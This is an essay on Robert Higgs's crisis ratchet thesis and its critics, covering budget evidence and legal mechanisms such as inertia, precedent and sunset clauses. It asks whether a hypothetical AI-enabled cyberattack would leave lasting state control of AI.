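# Would an AI disaster leave lasting state control of AI? The crisis ratchet thesis and its evidence

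## What does the ratchet thesis claim, and what would it mean for AI?

The crisis ratchet thesis is a claim about how governments grow. In a war, a depression or some other emergency, a government takes powers it did not have before. When the emergency passes it gives some of them back and keeps the rest, so it ends up more powerful than it would have been had the emergency never happened. The name comes from the mechanical ratchet, a toothed wheel that turns freely one way and catches when someone tries to turn it the other. (The image slightly overstates the claim. A real ratchet does not slip back at all, and governments usually do retreat some distance.)

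The American economic historian Robert Higgs set out the best-known version of the thesis in 1987, in a history of the United States federal government. The thesis matters for artificial intelligence because someone may one day use an AI system to cause a disaster, and a government may respond by putting the technology under its security agencies. If Higgs is right, part of that control would remain long after engineers had repaired the damage. There is less to worry about if he is wrong, or right only about some kinds of power.

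### The claim in exact form

An episode counts as a ratchet in Higgs's sense only if state power jumps well above its earlier level, then falls from its peak but stays above the level it would have reached without the crisis. That gap must last indefinitely, or at least until the next crisis. Growth with no later fall doesn't count, and neither does a rise that disappears after fifteen years, leaving state power where it would have been anyway. The economist Christopher Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs* (2024), identifies the ratchet effect with this gap between the path after the crisis and the path without one.

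The retention share is the part of a crisis increase that survives, measured against what would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a government spends 10 per cent of national income before a war, and its spending is already creeping upward. At the height of the war it spends 31 per cent, instead of the 11 per cent it would have spent without the war. Some years after the peace it settles at 17 per cent, instead of 12. The war added 20 points at its peak and 5 of them remain, so the retention share is a quarter. Comparing both figures with the original 10 per cent would incorrectly give 7 points out of 21, or a third.

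Nobody can observe the path without the crisis. Higgs also conjectured that crises feed the ordinary growth between them. In his view, heavy wartime taxes may have accustomed Americans to the taxes that later funded the welfare state, and without the wars the trend itself might have flattened. The no-crisis line would then be lower, and the same records would give a higher retention share. This stronger version of the thesis may be true, but it is much harder to check.

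### From British budgets to American powers

The idea is older than Higgs's book. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom*, Peacock and Wiseman (1961) traced British government spending from 9 per cent of gross national product in 1890 to 37 per cent in 1955. Spending peaked in years of war or preparation for war (1900, 1918, 1943, 1952) and levelled off between the peaks, each time at a higher level than before. The two economists found that no existing theory explained this pattern.

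Peacock and Wiseman's explanation assumes that governments like to spend, citizens dislike paying more tax, and governments have to take some notice of citizens. In quiet times, the level of tax people will tolerate holds spending down. During a major war, people accept taxes they would once have refused, and they go on accepting them in peacetime. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect, and later economists have tested it on the accounts of other countries. They compared it to a horse's saddle, which is harder to put on than to keep on. They also described an "inspection effect", in which a war makes governments and peoples notice problems they had overlooked. They did not claim that every upheaval must raise spending permanently.

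In *Crisis and Leviathan*, Higgs applied the same pattern to authority. The book covers the depression of 1893–1896, the Progressive Era, the First World War, the Great Depression and the Second World War, with a further chapter that continues into the 1980s. Higgs includes the 1890s as a crisis that produced no ratchet. According to a summary by the Independent Institute, the think tank that publishes the current edition, unemployment reached 18 per cent and columns of jobless men marched on Washington. President Grover Cleveland was still able to refuse federal relief, keep the gold standard and oppose an income tax, because opinion at the time did not favour a larger federal role.

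So for Higgs, a crisis enlarges the state only if it arrives when people already think the government ought to act. This condition makes the thesis more believable but also harder to refute, since a defender can explain any crisis that produced no ratchet by saying the climate of opinion was wrong. The condition is useful only if someone can describe that climate before knowing how the crisis turned out.

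Higgs mainly wants to explain the widening range of things a government may order people to do. A government can fight a war by offering wages high enough to attract the soldiers it needs, or it can draft them. The draft looks cheaper in the budget but extends the government's power further. When the United States ended conscription in 1973, the army had to pay better, so government grew by the usual measure of spending even though it had stopped compelling young men to serve. Coyne makes the general point that an agency with a small budget may hold a wide range of powers.

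This is probably the most useful part of Higgs's work for thinking about AI. A government could require permission to train large models, order secrecy, or give itself the right to read a company's records, all at very little cost, so a researcher who looked only at budgets could miss these powers.

Authority is harder to measure than spending, though, because it has no agreed unit. In a later defence of the thesis, the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs complained that fellow economists took it for a hypothesis about spending and dismissed it whenever spending fell back. Higgs's counterexample is the circle around Henry Stimson, secretary of war from 1940 to 1945. Many of Stimson's wartime subordinates came to enjoy government power and later ran American foreign policy in the Cold War, a legacy that would not show up in budget data.

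The complaint has some merit, but anyone who searches statutes, court rulings, careers and attitudes for a lasting trace of a war will find one, so no evidence could count against the thesis. A better test is to name particular powers and ask whether each one ended. Higgs writes as an advocate of limited government who regrets what the ratchet did, but a reader can accept the historical pattern without sharing the regret.

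### What people confuse with a ratchet

Governments also grow for reasons unrelated to emergencies. At the turn of the twentieth century, the German economist Adolph Wagner argued that public spending rises faster than output in any developing society. Econlib's *Government Growth*, an entry in an online economics library, describes both kinds of growth in the United States, with sudden crisis jumps on top of a century-long upward trend. Another entry, Econlib's *Government Spending*, objects that a ratchet cannot explain why spending stayed stable for so long before 1929 or why it has grown steadily since 1953.

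That objection counts against the view that crises explain all government growth. It is weaker against Higgs, who rejects single-cause accounts and grants that government would have grown without crises too. But it does show why a bigger state in 1960 than in 1910 is weak evidence that crises caused the growth. Similarly, legislatures are already writing rules for AI, so some of the controls in force five years after a disaster would have been adopted without one.

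A deliberate permanent reform is harder to distinguish from a ratchet, partly because Higgs makes little effort to do so. Econlib cites New York City's rent controls, which date from the Second World War, as a wartime measure that remained in peacetime law. The Independent Institute lists federal social insurance among the legacies of the Depression. But Congress used that crisis to pass old-age pensions that it openly intended to keep, and voters could judge them on those terms. The two cases look alike if one measures only state power, but only the rent controls fit the worry that a government will obtain a power by promising it is temporary and then keep it. The distinction matters for AI because a licensing law that a legislature debates and passes as permanent, even in response to a disaster, differs from an emergency order that officials keep renewing.

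A leader who seizes power under cover of an emergency is doing something else again. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, Hitler's government suspended civil liberties and used the suspension to destroy the opposition that might have restored them. Higgs's story needs no such plot. Elections go ahead on schedule, courts sit, and officials may act from the best of motives. Higgs insists that a government is many institutions whose members quarrel and bargain, and not one machine with a single will. The ratchet is supposed to work in a healthy democracy, and that is why it could matter even in a country where nobody fears a coup. (A captured emergency is the worse outcome. It is also a different risk, and evidence about one says little about the other.)

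### A disaster with AI in it

In this report, an AI misuse disaster is large-scale harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI, such as a biological attack or a cyberattack on banks or power grids. The term does not cover accidents, or harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people running it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. News Wire's *Reserve Bank warns AI is speeding up cyber-attacks on NZ banks* (2026) uses the term in much this way when it reports that such models leave banks less time to fix software flaws before attackers find them. This year's frontier models will soon be ordinary, so a law that covers "frontier models" will cover different systems each year unless legislators define the term by a fixed threshold.

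An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Neither the developer nor a government can switch off or recall the copies. A government can more easily control a model that a company keeps on its own servers, because it can order the company to block a user or withdraw the service.

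Securitized control means that security agencies govern a technology on security grounds, using secrecy, licensing, surveillance or state ownership instead of ordinary regulation. A product-safety rule is public and a company can usually challenge it in court, whereas a classified directive may be hard even to discuss. In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have repeatedly treated powerful technologies this way, from tanks and missiles to surveillance and supercomputers, and that frontier AI is now drawing the same attention. "Locked down" can mean very different degrees of control, since private firms sell supercomputers to universities but cannot sell missiles as freely.

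Officials already treat an AI-enabled cyber disaster as a real possibility. According to the Small Wars Journal (2026), the AI company Anthropic concluded in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to try to break into technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit software flaws, the heads of large banks met urgently with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell on April 7, 2026. *When machines attack* (Yong 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, finds that frontier models can carry out complex multi-step cyber operations, which reduces the expertise, time and money that a sophisticated attack requires.

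Fallbacks are also limited. Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, told financial firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). In a survey of 25 central banks, 92 per cent said that offline ways to pay were limited or unavailable (Tronco, 2026, *Central banks call a 24-hour payments outage a 'critical or significant' threat*).

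Suppose a democracy with its own large AI companies (the United States fits best) suffers a cyberattack. The attackers use AI to find flaws in software that many banks and electricity companies share. Card payments, cash machines and power fail in several regions, and restoring them takes a week. Shops close or take only cash, wages arrive late, and some people die because medical equipment loses power. Investigators conclude that the attackers planned the operation with a frontier model, using stolen accounts, and did the rest with an open-weight model whose safeguards they had removed.

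The government acts before the investigation is over. It orders AI companies to hand over records of who has used their models and for what. It requires a licence to train or release any model above a certain capability, halts new open-weight releases, and stations security officials inside the leading companies. Much of the evidence behind these orders is secret, and ministers describe all the measures as temporary.

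The warnings from central banks and regulators concern finance. The power cuts and the week-long duration are added assumptions. The scenario is deliberately severe because a smaller attack might lead only to hearings.

### Three separate questions

Government powers over AI seem likely to rise after a week like that, but Cleveland's refusal in the 1890s shows that a government can go through a terrible crisis without taking new powers. The April 2026 meeting shows that senior officials will move fast on a warning alone, but a meeting is little evidence of what new powers a legislature or a court would accept.

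Suppose that three years after the attack, the halt on open-weight releases has ended and the security officials have left, but the licences and the access to user records are still in force. Two of the four controls remain, but this does not make the retention share one half, because the four are not equally important and the country might have adopted licensing by then without any attack. For powers of this kind, the retention share helps frame the comparison, but any single number would be false precision.

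As a description, the ratchet thesis leaves open whether the controls that remain are harmful. A control that outlives its crisis may be a mistake that nobody has bothered to undo, or it may be a sensible precaution that people saw the need for only because of the crisis, which Peacock and Wiseman call the inspection effect. In the scenario, licences might keep the next attackers away from the most dangerous models. They might also keep those models from the engineers who defend banks and power grids. Yong lists faster discovery of flaws and faster response to attacks among frontier AI's benefits for defenders.

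## Why would a power taken in an emergency not be given back?

In the scenario, AI companies still need licences and still hand over user records three years after the attack. These requirements rest on emergency powers, which are legal authorities that a government may use only in a declared or recognised emergency, or that it first obtained in one. Fear could explain why the government took these powers in the first week, but it doesn't explain well why the government still has them in the third year, because fear fades. Anyone who believes in the ratchet has to explain why an emergency power is harder to give up than it was to take. Higgs names several causes, and critics have a decent answer to most of them.

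### The five phases

Coyne lists Higgs's five phases of government growth around a crisis. In pre-crisis normality, government grows at its ordinary pace. Expansion begins when something goes badly wrong and citizens call on the government to "do something". At maturity, the increase peaks. During retrenchment, the government gives up some of its emergency powers, agencies and spending. In post-crisis normality, ordinary growth resumes, but government is larger than it would have been without the crisis.

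Hardly anyone disputes that governments gain power in an emergency, and the argument is over why they later give back only part of it. Higgs argues that power expands because an emergency raises both the demand for government controls and the supply of them, provided people already believe that government ought to act. Even Vermeule (2008), a leading critic of the ratchet, grants in *Emergency Lawmaking after 9/11 and 7/7* that executives usually gain authority in emergencies. He asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them.

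One of Higgs's answers is that giving back some powers makes a government less likely to give back the rest. When it visibly drops some of its measures, people feel that things are returning to normal and worry less that the emergency has cost them their freedoms, so they resist the remaining measures less. In the scenario, the departure of the security officials might calm people about the licences. It might also encourage opponents, having won one repeal, to try for another. Settling the question would require evidence that opposition to the remaining powers fell after the first repeals.

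### Agencies, staff and people who profit

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, argues that people inside and outside government create the ratchet by exploiting the crisis. They act in every phase, pursuing their aims through new staff, policies, agencies, statutes and court rulings. An opportunist in this sense need not have bad motives. A police chief who has been asking for wiretaps for ten years would count, as would a company with scanners to sell or a reformer with a pension bill already written. During the expansion these people get their proposals adopted, and during retrenchment they defend what they won.

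Opportunism alone doesn't explain why emergency powers last, because people pursue their own aims in quiet times too. Suppose a police chief wants wiretaps for ten years and gets them only after a crisis. The crisis can explain why the chief got them, but the chief's wish to keep them is no stronger than the earlier wish to have them, which wasn't enough to get them. The crisis must also leave behind something that helps the chief keep them.

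An emergency can leave behind a new agency, with a payroll, a building and a director who can testify that the danger persists. Officials also get used to working with fewer restraints. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), a long study of emergency powers in democracies, gives the example of Israel, where a 1948 ordinance let the government issue emergency regulations. Until the early 1970s, governments used this power rarely and mostly for security. From 1974, after the Yom Kippur War, they used it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary affairs. A scholar whom Gross cites found that ministers often ordered employees back to work when nothing was especially urgent or when milder means were available, because an order was less trouble than negotiating with a union. The scholar described the effect on officials as "narcotic".

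Staff probably do preserve emergency powers, but mainly where they have made permanent careers in the agency and its task can be adapted to peacetime. Legislatures and presidents can close agencies, and often do. The United States shut its War Production Board within months of the end of the Second World War. Almost every agency has staff who want to keep their jobs, so that wish cannot explain why some agencies close and others don't. Some wartime officials even want to leave, because they came from private companies and have careers to go back to. The Israeli power lasted without needing an agency of its own, because ministers kept finding new uses for it.

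Explanations based on beneficiaries outside government face a similar difficulty, because lobbying keeps a power in place only if the organised winners are stronger than the organised losers. A contractor or a protected industry may gain a great deal from an emergency measure whose cost is spread thinly over millions of people, few of whom will lobby against it. This idea is familiar and well supported in political economy. But many emergency controls hurt organised groups and spread the benefits thinly. A price freeze hurts every seller, and sellers are usually better organised than shoppers, so the same reasoning predicts a quick repeal.

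Gross describes an imbalance that requires no lobby. If a measure seems to fall only on foreigners or an unpopular minority, most voters believe they are gaining security without giving anything up, and politicians can impose heavy burdens on that group with little resistance. About 80 per cent of Americans rejected racial profiling before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and 60 per cent supported it afterwards. Gross warns that people who approve of a measure may later be subjected to it themselves, because the definition of the suspect group can change and nobody thought to write safeguards into the law. The polls show that opinion changed quickly, but not that the change lasted.

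### Laws that stay until someone repeals them

Most statutes remain in force until a legislature repeals them. The Mercatus Center's *A Dozen Dangerous Presumptions of Crisis Policymaking* gives this as a main reason why formal changes, even hasty ones, tend to become entrenched for years and sometimes decades.

This can happen without lobbying, panic or anyone changing their mind, as an invented example shows. Suppose the government's surveillance powers can change only if the president, the House and the Senate all agree. On a scale from 0 to 10, the powers are now at 4. The president wants them at 7, the House at 5 and the Senate at 3. The Senate would block any increase, and the president and the House would block any decrease, so the powers stay at 4.

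Then terrorists attack, and each of the three wants 3 points more than before, so their preferred levels are now 10, 8 and 6. All of them like 6 better than 4, so they pass a law that raises the powers to 6. Some years later the danger has gone and everyone's preferences have returned to where they started. The House and the Senate now want a cut, but the president, who wants 7, vetoes it. The powers stay at 6 unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override.

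In the same example, a larger increase would have been partly reversed. If the crisis law had gone to 7.5, all three would later have agreed to trim it. But the president would have refused to go below 6.5, so at least 2.5 of the 3.5 added points would have remained.

American law makes a president's emergency powers hard to take back. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 let Congress end a declared emergency by a simple majority of both houses, without the president's signature. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down provisions of this kind in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case. Congress amended the act in 1985, and ending an emergency now takes a joint resolution, which the president can veto. A president who keeps renewing an emergency therefore needs the support of only a little more than a third of one chamber to block an override. The Cato Institute blames *Chadha* in large part for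 the failure of the 1970s reforms.

There are two good objections to inertia as a cause of the ratchet. The first is that if a crisis made everyone want less government, the same three vetoes would preserve the cut. That is correct, so inertia produces growth only because emergencies usually make people want the state to do more. The second is that legislators can anticipate the problem and attach a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. In the example, the powers would then fall back to 4 unless the Senate agreed to keep them, and the Senate would have no reason to agree. Soon after Congress put sunset clauses into the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Gross doubted that such clauses would make much difference, because legislatures so often renew temporary laws. Still, renewal requires a vote, and the power's defenders have to find the majority.

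Inertia is also weaker in Britain, where a new government with a parliamentary majority can repeal almost any law without facing a presidential veto. If emergency laws last there too, something other than inertia must be keeping them in place.

### Court rulings as precedents

When a court upholds an emergency measure, lawyers can cite the decision in later cases. Gross points out that this can weaken constitutional protections well beyond emergencies, because many of them apply equally to everyone. If judges let the police search a suspected terrorist's home on weak evidence, the police have a better argument for searching a suspected burglar's home on similar evidence. Judges in ordinary criminal cases may also hesitate to restrict the police because the same restrictions would apply in future terrorism cases.

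However, American courts have long deferred to the government during a crisis and mostly asserted themselves once the immediate danger has passed. Lawson notes this pattern in *Ordinary Powers in Extraordinary Times*, a 2007 essay that defends the deference. Courts can also end a power that they approved earlier. In 1924 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court, in a case about rent control in Washington, that a law which depends on an emergency may cease to operate when the emergency ends. Vermeule, in *Holmes on emergencies*, calls this "ex post sunsetting", because the judges in effect supply the expiry date that the legislature left out.

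In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the best-known emergency precedent, the Supreme Court upheld the order under which the government removed and incarcerated 120,000 Japanese Americans. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* (2019) recounts that some courts and scholars later cited the case as authority for extreme deference to the government, while others cited it as a warning. In 2018 the Court declared that *Korematsu* had been wrong on the day it was decided, in a ruling that upheld a ban on entry to the United States from several mostly Muslim countries. So a bad precedent does not compel later judges to repeat the mistake, though it may give a judge who already wants to defer something to cite. Precedent looks like one of the weaker reasons that emergency powers last. It matters most for secret measures, since nobody can challenge a power in court if they don't know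 about it.

### How exceptions come to seem normal

Higgs thinks the most important lasting effect of a crisis is a change in what the public believes. People who have lived through an emergency expect more of the government and tolerate more from it. Gross's account of how exceptional measures become normal adds some detail.

According to Gross, each emergency changes the standard by which people judge the next. In a first crisis, officials compare a proposed measure with ordinary law, and it looks drastic. In the next, they compare it with what the government did last time. Gross likens this to a patient who needs larger and larger doses of a medicine to get the same relief. Once the government has adopted something stronger, the older measure looks moderate and even respectable.

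His fullest case begins on August 20, 1988, when the IRA bombed a military bus in County Tyrone, Northern Ireland, killing eight British soldiers and wounding 28 other people. The British government responded with security measures that included a limit on the right to silence, so that a court could hold a suspect's refusal to answer questions against them. Ministers said the limit was aimed at terrorists in Northern Ireland, but the order Parliament approved applied to every criminal suspect there. In 1994 Parliament put nearly the same words into the ordinary criminal law of England and Wales. Opponents fought harder this time, but many of them had let the earlier order pass, and the public had spent six years getting used to the idea that the right could be limited.

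The sequence is striking, but it proves less than Gross wants it to. The British were already arguing in the early 1970s about professional criminals who abused the right to silence, so the proposal to limit that right predated the bomb and might eventually have succeeded without it. Parliament also passed the 1994 act openly, as permanent law. The case is better evidence of opportunism, in which a government uses a crisis to pass an existing proposal, than of a government failing to return a temporary power.

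Gross's other main case is more troubling. In 1945 the British authorities in Palestine issued emergency regulations that amounted almost to martial law, and Jewish lawyers there condemned them as a grave danger to life and freedom. Israel kept the regulations when it became independent. In 1951 Menachem Begin, then leader of the opposition, called them Nazi, tyrannical and immoral. When Begin later led the government, it reformed the rules on detention, but its official commentary said that a state under siege since its foundation could not do without special measures. Begin's beliefs, or at least his public position, had plainly shifted. Nearly all of the regulations were still in force when Gross wrote. But Israeli leaders of all parties believed that the danger had never ended, so the case is weak evidence for a ratchet, in which powers outlast the threat that justified them.

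The general objection to explaining a power's survival by changed beliefs is that the explanation is too easy to invoke. If the only evidence that opinion shifted is that the power survived, then citing the shift explains nothing. A series of polls about one particular power, taken before a crisis, during it and some years after, would be better evidence. People may also trust the government less after a crisis if they discover that officials abused the emergency.

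### Posner and Vermeule's case against the ratchet

*Accommodating Emergencies*, by the law professors Posner and Vermeule (2003), is the most thorough attack on the thesis. After September 11, American lawyers were arguing about whether judges should defer to the president in an emergency, as they usually had. Civil libertarians opposed deference, partly because they expected the president to keep any power the courts conceded for good. Posner and Vermeule wanted to defend deference, so they set out to show that this expectation had no foundation. The ratchet they attack is narrower than Higgs's, since it concerns constitutional protections and the power of the executive, but most of their argument applies to both.

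They argue first that a ratchet needs a mechanism that lets power rise but keeps it from falling, and that nobody has identified one. If Congress and the courts can loosen the rules when danger appears, they can tighten them when it passes. Lawson, who admits to leaning "toward the fanatical" on liberty, similarly complains that people who claim governments consistently misjudge emergencies rarely give a plausible reason why the errors should persist. This criticism is fair to make of careless writing about emergencies, but it goes too far as a general claim. The example of the president and the two chambers shows that ordinary veto rules can keep power from falling, without any special theory of human nature.

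Posner and Vermeule also say that the thesis makes implausible assumptions about the rationality of people who consent to constitutional changes in an emergency. If everyone knows that emergency powers are never given back, a sensible legislator will take the permanent loss into account and grant less power, or grant it for a limited time. The ratchet would continue only if people made the same mistake in crisis after crisis.

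This is the best of their arguments, and it refutes any version of the thesis in which voters are simply fools, but not the other versions. A legislator may foresee that the power will last and still vote for it, because a week's delay seems worse. Many of those who agree will also never bear the burden, which may fall on a minority, as Gross argues, or on people who are still children. The sunset clauses in the PATRIOT Act are some evidence of foresight. Vermeule later examined that act and two other laws passed within a year of a major terrorist attack, the 2001 authorisation to use military force and Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, to test the common worry that frightened legislators grant unlimited powers. But even a law that rational legislators drafted with care can outlast the conditions they had in mind.

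Posner and Vermeule instead attribute the growth of executive power to long-term changes in technology and population. On their account, a country with aircraft, missiles and a national economy needs faster central decisions than a country of farms, and would have needed them even without wars. Gross concedes that the complexity of modern society played an important part, but writes that emergencies produced "quantum leaps". He cites the Depression and the Second World War in the United States, the Algerian War in France and the First World War in Britain.

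A jump in state power during a crisis does not settle the question, because the crisis might only have brought forward a change that was coming anyway. Suppose that technology would have led a country to create a certain agency by 1955, and a war leads it to do so in 1942. For thirteen years the state is bigger than it would otherwise have been, but after 1955 it is not, so by Higgs's own definition there was no ratchet. To tell a ratchet from a change that only came early, a researcher would have to check whether similar countries that escaped the crisis had similar state powers a few decades later. Posner and Vermeule are right that defenders of the thesis have often skipped this comparison, but their own explanation needs it just as much, so they are less convincing when they call that explanation "more plausibly" correct.

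Posner and Vermeule also observe that individual rights have grown. If every emergency left Americans with fewer protections, they should have very few after two centuries of emergencies, but in many respects they have more than ever. This counts heavily against the idea that each emergency shrinks liberty, though Posner and Vermeule also criticise the opposite idea, that emergencies expand rights. The overall trend in rights still cannot show whether one particular power ended, because protections for speech can grow while the government's access to private records grows too.

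Finally, Posner and Vermeule ask why a ratchet would be bad. It prevents a return to the old arrangement, but sometimes the old arrangement deserved to go. This is a claim about the value of what remains, so a person could accept it and still accept all of Higgs's history. Whether lasting state control of AI could be right is likewise a separate question from whether a disaster would lead to it.

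### Tushnet's reply, and the answer to it

The constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet agreed that the evidence for the ratchet was weak, but gave a different account of what happens in an emergency. In *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, Tushnet (2004) argues that officials use emergencies to enact policies they already favoured. In quiet times, other people's objections hold them back. An attack weakens those objections, and officials can use the public's fear, and exaggerate the threat, to get the policies through. None of this requires anyone to panic. Tushnet rejects the usual arguments for the ratchet, but his account is close to Higgs's opportunism.

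Replying in *Emergencies and Political Change*, Posner and Vermeule (2004) accept Tushnet's main conclusions and credit him with separating two effects that writers on emergencies tend to conflate. One is that an emergency can supply information. Before September 11, airline security rested on the assumption that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the aircraft, and the attacks showed that both were false. The other is that an emergency can loosen political constraints without giving anyone new information. Some officials had already worried about attacks even worse than those of September 11, and valued civil liberties less than most Americans did, but they could not get their way until the attacks happened.

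This distinction helps in judging the policies that remain after a crisis. If people learn that a danger is greater than they thought, they have good reason to keep some of the new precautions for as long as the danger lasts, and the resulting change in policy is a correction. A loosened constraint, however, should tighten again as fear subsides. If the policy remains after that, it is because repeal is difficult, and the majority now living with it might never have chosen it in calmer times.

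Where they part from Tushnet is over whether the new policies are likely to be bad. Politicians use tricks in normal times as well, say Posner and Vermeule, and there is no reason to think them more cynical in an emergency. Citizens pay more attention and care more about the common good. Wars have often widened the vote, because soldiers could demand it and elites needed their help, and colonies have won independence in return for their part in a war. To the Civil War the United States owes emancipation, and to the Depression it owes social security and labour regulation. (They also credit the First World War with creating the income tax. Congress had in fact passed it in 1913, before the war began, though the war raised the rates enormously.)

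Their examples are good, but nearly all the bargains they describe arose because a government needed millions of people to fight, work or pay. A government that needs only a few companies and a security agency to deal with a crisis has much less reason to offer the public anything in return. The point about motives also doesn't fully answer Tushnet's worry. Even if politicians are as honest as before, more of their proposals will pass, both good and bad, if fewer people can stop them. The share of these additional proposals that are bad depends on what the opposition had been blocking.

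The reply also weakens the earlier article. Posner and Vermeule now praise emergencies for unsettling "an entrenched status quo", and they list reforms that lasted for generations. But if the old arrangements were so entrenched that only a disaster could shift them, their replacements can become entrenched too, and entrenchment is most of the mechanism Posner and Vermeule had said was missing. They could answer that entrenchment protects freedoms as readily as government powers, as emancipation shows. That seems right, and it means the state does not always gain from a crisis. The more modest claim that remains is that whatever a crisis changes tends to stay changed, and that crises more often than not add to what the state can do.

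### Do societies learn from their emergencies?

Tushnet (2003) had already suggested a reason for optimism in *Defending Korematsu?*, which describes a pattern in American wars. The government acts under uncertainty and makes predictable errors. After the war, people come to regard its actions as violations of civil liberties, and the violations in the next war are somewhat smaller. Tushnet defends the *Korematsu* decision only as a step in this learning process. He says the process preserves a constitutional framework in which threats to civil liberties will always recur, so he does not expect it to end.

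Tushnet's view is nearly the opposite of Gross's. Gross's argument implies that each emergency should start from a higher level of state power than the last, while Tushnet's implies that each should do less harm. The American record partly supports both. After September 11 the government did not intern tens of thousands of American citizens because of their ancestry, as it had in 1942, and the memory of that internment is probably part of the reason. But it did gain new powers to fight terrorism through the PATRIOT Act, and it detained some citizens as enemy combatants.

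The two accounts may be compatible if people learn mainly from harm they can see. Prisoners from the internment camps came home, told their story and eventually won an apology, whereas someone whose messages an agency has read may never find out. If that explains the difference, societies should improve more at avoiding public cruelties than at avoiding secret intrusions. This is a conjecture, and Tushnet and Gross do not put it this way. It suggests that learning depends on disclosure, so it would be harder under securitized control, which has secrecy as one of its defining features.

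### Which causes are general?

Inertia is the strongest candidate for a general explanation. It requires only that everyone with a veto agrees to increase government power during an emergency, that the resulting law has no expiry date, and that at least one of them later prefers the new level of power to a lower one. Those conditions are common and don't depend on anyone's character. The effect should be strongest in systems with many vetoes, such as the American one, and weaken or disappear where a single majority can repeal the law or where the power ends unless legislators vote to renew it.

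New information is about as general an explanation, since any disaster teaches people something. Few would object to keeping a power for this reason. But it is hard to distinguish from inertia, because an official who wants to keep a power can always say that the crisis revealed a need for it. One partial check is whether the legislature would vote to restore the power if it had lapsed.

The remaining causes seem to reinforce inertia more than they act independently. Every crisis has opportunists, but they keep their gains only when repeal is difficult. Agencies need career staff and work that continues after the crisis if they are to last. Lobbying helps whichever side is better organised. Precedents matter when judges already want to defer, or when secrecy keeps challengers out of court. Changed beliefs could be more powerful than any of these, as Higgs supposes, and might explain why emergency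 laws last in countries with few vetoes. But the evidence for them is the weakest, because it comes mostly from cases where the proposal was older than the crisis or the threat had never gone away.

If this ranking is roughly correct, an emergency power that ends on a fixed date or places an obvious burden on organised groups is likely to disappear fairly soon. Rationing and price controls are examples. A power is likely to last if it has no end date, places little burden on people, and goes unnoticed by most of those it affects.

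## Do government budgets and cross-country data show a ratchet?

Legislatures vote on much of a government's spending again each year, so if emergency measures last mainly because of inertia, spending should fall back after a crisis more readily than legal powers do. Budgets are still the natural place to start, because treasuries have kept accounts for centuries and nobody has kept a comparable record of legal powers.

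### Calculating the retention share

As a formula, the retention share is one gap divided by another:

retention share = (level after the crisis − expected level at that date) ÷ (peak level − expected level at the peak)

Suppose a government spends 10 per cent of national income before a crisis, 30 per cent at the peak and 16 per cent some years afterwards. The retention share measured against the original 10 per cent is 6/20, or 30 per cent. If spending would have risen to 11 per cent by the peak and 13 per cent by the later date even without the crisis, the share is 3/19, or about 16 per cent.

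The result depends almost entirely on the estimate that spending would have reached 13 per cent without the crisis. If it would have reached 15 per cent, the share drops to 1/19, about 5 per cent, and at 16 per cent there is no ratchet at all. This is also the hardest number to estimate, because it is furthest from the last year of ordinary data. Measuring sooner would make it easier to estimate, but the government might not have finished cutting spending by then, for example because it was still bringing soldiers home.

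The United States in the First World War is an easier case, because the trend beforehand was almost flat. According to FEE, a free-market foundation, government's share of national product was 6 to 7 per cent early in the century, passed 21 per cent during the war and was about 8 per cent in the late 1920s. With 6.5 per cent as the expected level at both dates, the retention share is 1.5/14.5, or roughly 10 per cent, and the rest of the increase was reversed about as quickly as it had happened.

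The next jump, to 14 or 15 per cent of the economy during the New Deal, lasted longer, but part of it happened because the economy was collapsing. Government purchases hardly changed between 1930 and 1932, so their share rose as the economy shrank.

### Britain's plateaus

The British plateaus that Peacock and Wiseman found could have had more ordinary causes than a displacement effect, and they devote much of their book to trying to rule these out. Government spending rose forty-sevenfold in money terms between 1890 and 1955. Much of that was inflation and some was population growth, but real spending per head still rose sevenfold, and it rose in steps. Unemployment raised spending's share of national product in the 1930s, but not permanently.

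Peacock and Wiseman then removed the direct costs of war, such as interest on war debt, and finally even peacetime defence. The remaining spending was largely civilian, and it too had moved to a higher level with each world war. This was their most useful step because it showed that the plateaus were not just old war bills, which keep a country's spending higher for decades even if its government has taken on nothing new.

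The method cannot show how Britain's spending would have changed in peace, as Peacock and Wiseman acknowledge. Their own history suggests that it would have risen. After a Liberal government was elected in 1906, agreement grew that the state should spend more on welfare, and the vote was spreading to people who stood to gain from it. Without the wars, Britain might have reached similar spending by 1955, but more smoothly. Peacock and Wiseman could accept this, because they use the displacement effect mainly to explain when spending grew. But a crisis that only makes growth happen sooner is not a ratchet in Higgs's sense, so their account of Britain could be right even if Higgs's thesis does not hold there.

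Later economists had longer records and formal tests. In *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, Henry and Olekalns (2010) searched the ratio of British spending to national output since 1836 for structural breaks, which are dates when a series begins to behave differently. They found four, two of which coincide with major social upheavals. This is modest support. It shows that big upheavals can shift spending, as can other things, but judging how reliably upheavals do so would also require counting those that left no break.

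### War and spending in other countries

In *War Making and State Making*, the political scientists Rasler and Thompson (1985) studied Britain from 1700, the United States from 1792, France from 1815 and Japan from 1878, in each case up to about 1980. They used an intervention model, first describing how a budget series moves by itself, given that each year's budget mostly resembles the last, and then adding a term for the war. The term looks like a pulse if the war's effect fades and a step if it lasts.

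Global wars, the largest and most intense conflicts, tended to produce lasting increases in government spending, while most other wars between states produced only temporary changes. The lasting increases appeared in civilian as well as military spending, and some came before 1900, so they are not simply a product of the modern welfare state. Rasler and Thompson warn that the pattern does not hold everywhere.

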